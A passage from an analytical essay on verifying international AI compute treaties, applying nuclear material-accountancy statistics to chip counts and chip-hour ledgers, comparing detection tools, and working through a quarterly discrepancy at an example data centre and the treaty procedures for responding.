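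The diverter's best strategy is to spread the loss across periods in proportion to the covariance between each period's measurement error and the error in the total. If the periods are all alike, this means taking roughly the same amount from each, which is a steady skim.

For the million-chip fleet with independent monthly errors, splitting the annual test into monthly ones makes the skim harder to catch. A single annual test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 23% chance of catching it. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each of twelve monthly tests can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.43%, which raises the threshold from 1.645 standard errors to 2.63. The skim shifts each month's result by only 0.26 standard errors, so the twelve tests together have just a 10% chance of catching it.

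Avenhaus and Spannagel (1997), in *Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors*, call this behaviour counterintuitive and point out that it applies to space as well as time. Ten separate site accounts are less likely to catch an evenly spread skim than one account for the whole fleet. With an independent 3% bias at each site, the separate accounts have a 10% chance of catching the skim over the year, compared with 21% for the combined account. Avenhaus and Spannagel add that this generally holds but special cases may differ.

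The result concerns the pattern that is hardest to detect, and other patterns can be much easier to catch. If the state with a million chips does the whole run in one month, that month's signal is 3.2. The monthly tests then catch the run about 72% of the time, while the annual test still catches it 23% of the time. If the state takes all the hours from one of its ten sites, separate accounts catch it about 55% of the time and the combined account 21%. Separate accounts therefore give a cheat a reason to skim slowly and evenly, which at least delays its model.

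At the 100,000-chip site with independent errors, the annual test is almost certain to detect the skim, but the result comes too late, when the run is finished. Monthly tests with the stricter threshold are almost as likely to detect it within six months, when the run is half done. Each has about a 50% chance, so the probability of at least one alarm by then is about 98%.

Avenhaus (1984), in *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*, treats a high detection probability and a short detection time as separate aims. *Near Real Time Accountancy for Sequences of Triple Tank Systems* says the main purpose of frequent accounts is timely detection, and assumes that a yearly inventory of the whole plant will also catch losses with some probability. Inspectors under a compute agreement could likewise run a frequent test for abrupt diversion and an annual test for the total diverted over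 the year, dividing the allowed false alarms between them.

### Objections to the tests

Avenhaus and colleagues note that running every test at once, which had been proposed several times, would produce too many false alarms. They recommend two tests instead, one on the running sum and one on the adjusted balances. Together, these covered most of the loss patterns they tried, but they still miss a small constant loss.

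The adjusted tests also require the exact size of each error and how the errors in different periods relate to each other. The plant model supplied these figures. Avenhaus and colleagues left open how well the tests work when the figures are wrong. Nobody has these figures for a data centre yet, and the operator would know them better than the inspectors would.

Almost any test that runs indefinitely will also raise a false alarm eventually. Statisticians can measure such a test by the average time until its first false alarm, but a treaty body has to say at regular intervals whether each party has complied. Each test therefore has to end with a result on a fixed date, usually the end of the accounting period.

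The most serious objection is that all the results in the plant simulations assume the operator reports its measurements honestly, which inspectors can't assume of a suspected cheat. According to *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data*, when inspectors also have to check the operator's figures, the best test becomes one that combines the MUF with the differences between the operator's measurements and the inspectors' own, weighting the two by their uncertainties. The weighting matters because a cheat can hide part of a loss in real measurement error and part in false records. In a chip-time account, the matching evidence would be the difference between the operator's declared jobs and the Verifier's replays.

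### Making the error smaller

For a 90% chance of catching the run with a 5% false-alarm rate, the signal has to be about 2.9. If the error in the account is all bias, it can be at most 2.7% at the 100,000-chip site, 0.27% for a million chips and 0.1% for 2.8 million. The IAEA expects an error of 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, the lowest figure for any kind of bulk plant on its list. For a million chips, the Verifier would have to know the average utilisation to within about 0.13 percentage points.

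In nuclear accounting, staff reduce bias by measuring reference samples whose content they know, then correcting their instruments. Some bias always remains. Avenhaus and Spannagel add that some biases can be found only when several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results, which takes a lot of organisation. The equivalent for compute would be a set of standard jobs that both parties run on their own hardware, with an agreed method for timing them.

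The Verifier could also time the operator's real jobs when it repeats them, and so rely on measured times instead of a general guess about utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators may have to submit two versions of their code, one written to be easy to check and one that runs at the speed they claim. This works well if the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator can submit slow code, run a faster version in practice, and use the saved hours for the secret run.

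Baker and colleagues point out that a trick that speeds up a job may also change its pattern of power use, so a Verifier who compares this pattern with the declared code might notice the trick. But some verification methods can't be combined. For training, a Verifier can't assume both that the operator works as efficiently as possible and that its chips never repeat an operation, because efficient training usually involves repeats.

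Inspectors can also shrink the part of the account that depends on estimates. Suppose they could use power signatures or meters inside the chips to match 90% of a million-chip fleet's hours to declared jobs with negligible error. A 3% error on the other 10% would be only 0.3% of the total, and the secret run's signal would return to 2.6. Both methods are at an early stage, and nobody knows how close to 90% they would get.

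If chips could save weight snapshots, inspectors could check a random sample of them and would not need the balance. Under Shavit's method, if the cheat runs chips at full speed, a million-chip fleet would need about 760 checks a year for a 90% chance of finding the run, ten times as many as the example site needs for the same chance. At Shavit's rate, those checks would take less than one inspector-year.

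## Does an agreement need one ledger or two?

Inspectors who look for missing chips and inspectors who check hours are keeping two different records. The stock ledger lists which chips exist, where they are and who holds them. The flow ledger shows how the hours of those chips were used. Keeping both costs more and exposes more secrets than keeping one. The argument for doing so anyway has four premises:

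1. The agreement limits what chips do, and not only how many a party owns.
2. Inspectors who only count chips can't detect hours that an operator skims from chips in their racks.
3. Inspectors who only check hours learn nothing about chips that aren't on the books.
4. A party that wants to cheat will take whichever route nobody is watching.

If all four hold, a party that cheats on an agreement with only one ledger has a safe way to get the computing it wants. But each has exceptions.

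### When a count is enough

An agreement that only caps chip ownership needs one ledger, listing the chips each party owns. Baker and colleagues point out that a Verifier could then ask each party what it owns and check that it has no other large clusters. Compliance doesn't depend on how the chips are used, so nobody needs to record their use.

A low enough cap on chip ownership would also limit training. A state with 3,000 H100-equivalents couldn't finish a run of 10^26 operations within a year even if every chip ran at its theoretical peak. At 40% utilisation, the run would take more than two and a half years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to small clusters in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from both registration and monitoring because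 they would be too slow to reach its prohibited level of training compute.

The major powers own too many chips for a chip count alone to work everywhere. ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's supply is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than 900 times the 3,000 that would make a check on hours unnecessary. Governments would have to give up nearly all their AI computing to avoid having it monitored.

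Chips that stay switched off are another exception. Under the draft treaty, if the available checks can't rule out a forbidden job, the operator has to power the chips down, and inspectors verify that they stay off. This still requires a record of use, but the only permitted amount is zero, which a seal or a power meter can confirm.

Switching off part of a fleet also makes the rest easier to check. If a state with a million chips lets inspectors seal 900,000 of them, the hours account covers only the other 100,000. With a constant 3% error, the chance of catching a secret run of 10^26 operations then goes from 8% back up to 84%. But the state loses the use of 900,000 chips, and it could still break the seals openly and finish the run in less than a month. Scher and colleagues considered the stricter option of destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a state might need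 a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because they value existing AI services and think inspectors can track and check the hardware.

Parties can also avoid some record-keeping by restricting the wiring. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger stream of numbers that chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code. One group working alone at 40% utilisation would take about 62 years to do 10^26 operations, so the wiring could largely enforce a cap of that size by itself. The same group would reach 10^24 in seven and a half months, so the draft treaty's much lower cap would still need a record of hours. The restriction would fail if researchers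 learned to train large models over slow links, and the draft would restrict research into such methods.

### Could one record do both jobs?

Suppose every AI chip contained a reliable meter that also locked the chip once its allowance ran out, like the small security blocks in one of the designs Ansari reviews. Stolen and undeclared chips would lock too, so the Verifier could keep a single record of the allowances it had issued and the amount each chip had used.

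If this licensing system worked, it would be better than two separate ledgers. Baker and colleagues also expect that functions built into chips could eventually have smaller margins of error than other methods. But the authority that issues the allowances would need a list of chips and their keys, and inspectors would have to make sure factories put a lock in every chip. The parties would therefore still keep a stock ledger as part of the system. If a meter stopped reporting, someone would have to visit the site to find out whether the chip was broken, unplugged or gone.

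The lock also doesn't cover the chips already sold without one, which are equivalent to about 20 million H100s. A state with its own factories could leave the lock out of new chips. Such locks are unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s, so an agreement that started sooner would need both ledgers until then.

Another objection is that information from people could replace both ledgers. According to Baker and colleagues, a full whistleblower programme, staff interviews or national intelligence could each in principle cover every part of the verification task. An engineer can report a secret building as easily as a secret job. But they say it is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many accomplices the cheat needs and how loyal they are. Ledgers also make interviews more useful, because an interviewer who knows that a particular server is missing can ask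 a technician where it went.

### The route a cheat would take

If a state has a million chips, checking 291 serial numbers at random gives a 90% chance of catching a theft of 7,900 chips. If the state instead skims chip-hours that add up to the same computing over a year, an hours account with a constant 3% error has an 8% chance of catching it. A state that knows this will skim hours rather than steal chips. Doubling the serial-number checks to 582 would raise the chance of catching a theft to 99% but wouldn't help catch skimming, so the inspectorate should spend any additional money on checking hours.

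This reasoning depends on the two routes being about equally hard, and they may not be. Stealing chips requires a building, a power supply and loyal staff, while skimming hours may require disguising the job, which took far more compute in Kimpson and colleagues' small experiments. If one route is hard enough, most cheats may avoid it even when nobody is watching. One plausible case is a small country that imports all its chips from a party that reports the serial numbers. The seller's records would largely serve as a stock ledger there, and inspectors could concentrate on hours.

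Training spread over many small sites weakens both ledgers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then also have to cover small data centres, which are harder to find, so the stock ledger would be more likely to be incomplete. A state with 200 declared sites of 5,000 chips each could divert enough chip-hours for a run of 10^26 operations by using the equivalent of 40 chips at each site. Inspectors would need meters at all 200 sites to have even a small chance of noticing.

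The draft treaty bars parties from spreading their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and requires them to consolidate further if the treaty's technical body asks. Inspectors might, for instance, have to be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Consolidation would make it easier to count both chips and chip-hours, but the notes on If Anyone Builds It acknowledge that it would also make the chips easier to destroy if a party broke the treaty, which some governments would see as a reason to refuse.

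### Which tools find which diversion

Neither ledger, however well kept, will show chips that nobody entered, so the table treats undeclared chips and missing chips as separate problems.

| Tool | Missing chips | Skimmed hours | Chips never declared | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and identity tests | Yes | No | No | Manufacturers do some; no international inspectorate |
| Seals, cameras and watched doors | Yes, between counts | No | No | Used in nuclear verification |
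| Tracking chips from the factory | Supplies the list to check | No | Yes, for new chips | Designed |
| Satellite images and power records | Rarely | No | Large sites only | States use them now |
| Compute accounting | Hardly, since an absent chip can pass as idle | Yes, if the skim exceeds the error | No | Parts tested |
| Weight snapshots | Yes, if inspectors ask by serial number | Yes, for training | No | Designed |
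| Rerunning declared jobs | No | Only falsely described jobs | No | Tested on a small scale |
| Slow links between groups of chips | No | Hinders large training runs | No | Designed, from existing parts |
| Meters and locks inside chips | Yes, if the lock holds | Yes | Yes, if the chip has a lock | No prototype |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Usable now; success rate unknown |

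Only the last two tools in the table could address all three problems. Nobody has built the first, and the second has an unknown success rate. For now, a Verifier has to combine the other tools, and those that find skimmed hours are mostly different from those that find missing or undeclared chips.

### What the records give away

A stock ledger can reveal more than a list of targets. The register in the draft treaty also covers the connections between chips, which would show roughly what each cluster could train. The flow ledger is even more sensitive, because a list of hours alone shows when a large project started and how much of a country's computing it uses, and a list of jobs shows what the project is.

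Harack and colleagues call the problem the transparency–security tradeoff, meaning that states believe the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty may have to cover that work too. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues note that other parties might think this unfair. These sites would also be an obvious place for a cheating party to hide a forbidden run.

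In the design that Baker and colleagues prefer, a test inside a secure facility gives the Verifier only a yes or a no, so very little information leaves the site. They estimate that a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or a little training data, while the weights of a large model can be terabytes in size. A Verifier could therefore learn more than one bit without any risk to the weights, though the operator's methods might still leak.

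Less detailed records are another option. Ansari cites a proposal in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and give a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes fuller audits of customers' jobs, calls them relatively invasive, and suggests limiting them to customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours a quarter in high-risk countries. A record of hours alone will not reveal a training run that the operator reports as inference, so the parties must decide how much of that risk to accept in return for privacy.

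Confidentiality also depends on who receives the records. Under the draft treaty, the technical body must protect secrets, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so both would see every other party's records. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification without adequate limits could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. They would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

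These are strong objections to an inspectorate that can read everything, but weaker ones to a flow ledger, because the parties can choose how much detail the ledger holds. If a government won't disclose even its total chip-hours, though, the other parties can't verify a limit on training, and they may be better off negotiating to cap chip ownership or switch chips off.

### What the proposals choose

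The draft treaty has both ledgers. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would submit a register of its clusters listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, then update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared cluster, and factories that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The parties would also accept continuous on-site checks of total chip use, which could include cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs.

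Scher and colleagues put the stock ledger first because inspectors can't check the use of chips they haven't found. They reject a register of only new chips, even though new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

The draft's cap is probably too low to enforce with a ledger of chip-hours. A run of 10^24 operations takes 28,900 chip-days at the example site, which is about a third of the assumed measurement error for one month. That error could therefore hide about three such runs. This may be why the draft also allows slow links, limits on chip speed and forced shutdowns. If the chip-hour ledger isn't accurate enough, the shutdown rule turns the problem back into counting chips.

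In 2024, Scher and Thiergart set out nearly the same sequence for a limit on training. Governments would locate the chips, exclude sites that can't do a large run, and then have each remaining site show that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. They thought physical inspections to locate chips could start immediately, but expected it to be hard to check how known chips were being used. They suggested that giving inspectors more access could often make up for technology that isn't ready.

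Harack and colleagues focus on how chips are used. They think states can learn the broad shape of each other's computing and power infrastructure without cooperation, but not what the computers are doing. They judge that rules on the work done in data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides have verified, where tests can run without exposing secrets.

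For Baker and colleagues, the answer depends on the rule. Their general framework needs both a check for hidden chips and a check that all use of known data centres is accounted for, but some narrower rules need less. For example, to verify that a company ran the jobs it was required to run, inspectors only have to confirm those jobs and can ignore the rest of the site.

The agreement among these four proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher is an author of three and Miles Brundage of two. All four also assume that rivals will cooperate to a degree no government has yet accepted.

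Existing laws contain parts of each ledger but lack the independent checks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. US export controls restrict where chips go, but he found that the controls alone did not let officials confirm what buyers did with the chips afterwards. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access calls for exporters to find out more about users, but it doesn't measure hours.

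### One quarter at the example site

Suppose the example site has to account for a 90-day quarter. Its books list 100,000 chips, which can supply 9.0 million chip-days. The flow ledger contains these entries:

| Entry | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Verified work | 7.4 million |
| Idle time | 0.9 million |
| Maintenance | 0.4 million |
| Unexplained | 0.3 million |

At the end of the quarter, inspectors also do a full count and find 99,200 chips. If the 800 missing chips were gone for the whole quarter, they account for 72,000 of the unexplained chip-days. The other 228,000 need another explanation because they belong to chips that were in the building.

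Neither ledger alone would have been enough here. The 72,000 chip-days are only 0.8% of the total, far less than the 3% error assumed for the hours account, so inspectors who only checked hours could not have identified the loss of 800 chips. Inspectors who only counted chips would have found the missing 800 but had no reason to ask about the rest.

The count also changes how the inspectors should interpret the hours. If the monthly errors are independent, the standard error for the quarter is about 156,000 chip-days, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm above 257,000. The original gap of 300,000 exceeds that threshold, but the 228,000 left after accounting for the missing chips does not. If the error is a constant bias, the threshold is about 444,000 and neither figure reaches it. The inspectors have therefore established that 800 chips are missing, but the remaining gap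 in hours is ambiguous.

The subtraction is only valid if both ledgers use the same serial numbers. If the operator booked the missing chips as idle, their 72,000 chip-days are already part of the 0.9 million, and the whole 300,000 is still unexplained. The subtraction also depends on when the chips left. If cameras show that they left ten days before the count, they explain only 8,000 chip-days, and the remaining 292,000 would set off the alarm if the errors are independent.

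The flow ledger can also help check the count. Suppose the operator had put dummies in the 800 empty places. Inspectors picking chips at random from the whole site would need to test 287 for a 90% chance of finding a dummy. If the records show that 5,000 chips did no verified work all quarter, and the dummies are among them, testing 14 of those chips at random gives about the same chance. The operator could avoid this by recording work for the dummies, but it would then have to invent jobs that might fail a rerun.

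Counting hours can also help detect chips that aren't on the list. If verified work, idle time and maintenance had added up to 9.2 million chip-days, the operator would be claiming more than the 9 million that 100,000 chips can supply in 90 days. Either some of the work is false, or the building contains extra chips. Inspectors who only looked for the serial numbers in the register would have missed any extra chips.

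### Responding to the gap

Under the draft treaty, a party with a concern first asks the other party for an explanation. The other party must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain within five days. Baker and colleagues also begin with requests for clarification. They cite studies of arms control that recommend a permanent commission of experts, where the parties can deal with ambiguities and technical violations before these become political disputes.

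At the example site, the first question is where the 800 chips are. The operator may have moved them to another hall, sent them back to the manufacturer or scrapped them. Under the draft, it should have given 14 days' notice of any transfer and waited for approval. Broken chips stay on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction. The Verifier can object to a missing notice without alleging that anyone stole computing power. If the operator produces the chips and the paperwork, the parties can settle the matter by correcting the register.

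The 228,000 missing chip-days are harder to settle, because nobody can measure last quarter again. The most likely innocent explanation is that the Verifier overestimated the site's efficiency. If the site's engineers reached 38.8% utilisation instead of the assumed 40%, the declared jobs would have used all the missing chip-days. Inspectors can time standard jobs on the site's chips to see which figure is closer, although an operator who wants to appear inefficient could run them slowly.

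If doubts remain, Baker and colleagues suggest a focused investigation, in which the Verifier applies its normal methods more intensively to the suspicious part. At the example site, inspectors could rerun more of the quarter's stored jobs or interview the staff of one hall. This takes both sides time, which gives an honest operator a reason to keep careful records. The Verifier might then ask for more intrusive access. Baker and colleagues would first let the operator's own relevant employees inspect the declarations, and would let the Verifier's staff read the code only as a last resort, because that breaks the promise of confidentiality.

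In an extreme case, the Verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At Baker and colleagues' price of $2 an hour for an H100, a week's pause at the example site would cost about $34 million in computing time. The pause would stop a secret run on the declared chips but would not affect the 800 missing ones if they are running elsewhere.

To look for those, the other parties might want to inspect an unregistered building. The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. The host state has to grant access within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But an inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. The draft doesn't take away the vote of the state under suspicion, so either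 country could block a search of its own territory. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Baker and colleagues report that nobody has ever carried out a challenge inspection under that treaty.

The parties may also have to respond to a gap that they never explain. If the site had 228,000 unexplained chip-days every quarter, the gap would total 912,000 after a year, nearly a third of what a run of 10^26 operations needs, and no single quarter would have justified an accusation. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to discourage a state from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one. If the agreement gives each party an allowance of chip-days, the simplest partial penalty would be to deduct the unexplained amount from the next quarter's allowance. An honest operator would lose about 2.5% of a quarter's computing, and a cheat would lose as many declared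 chip-days as it had gained in secret.
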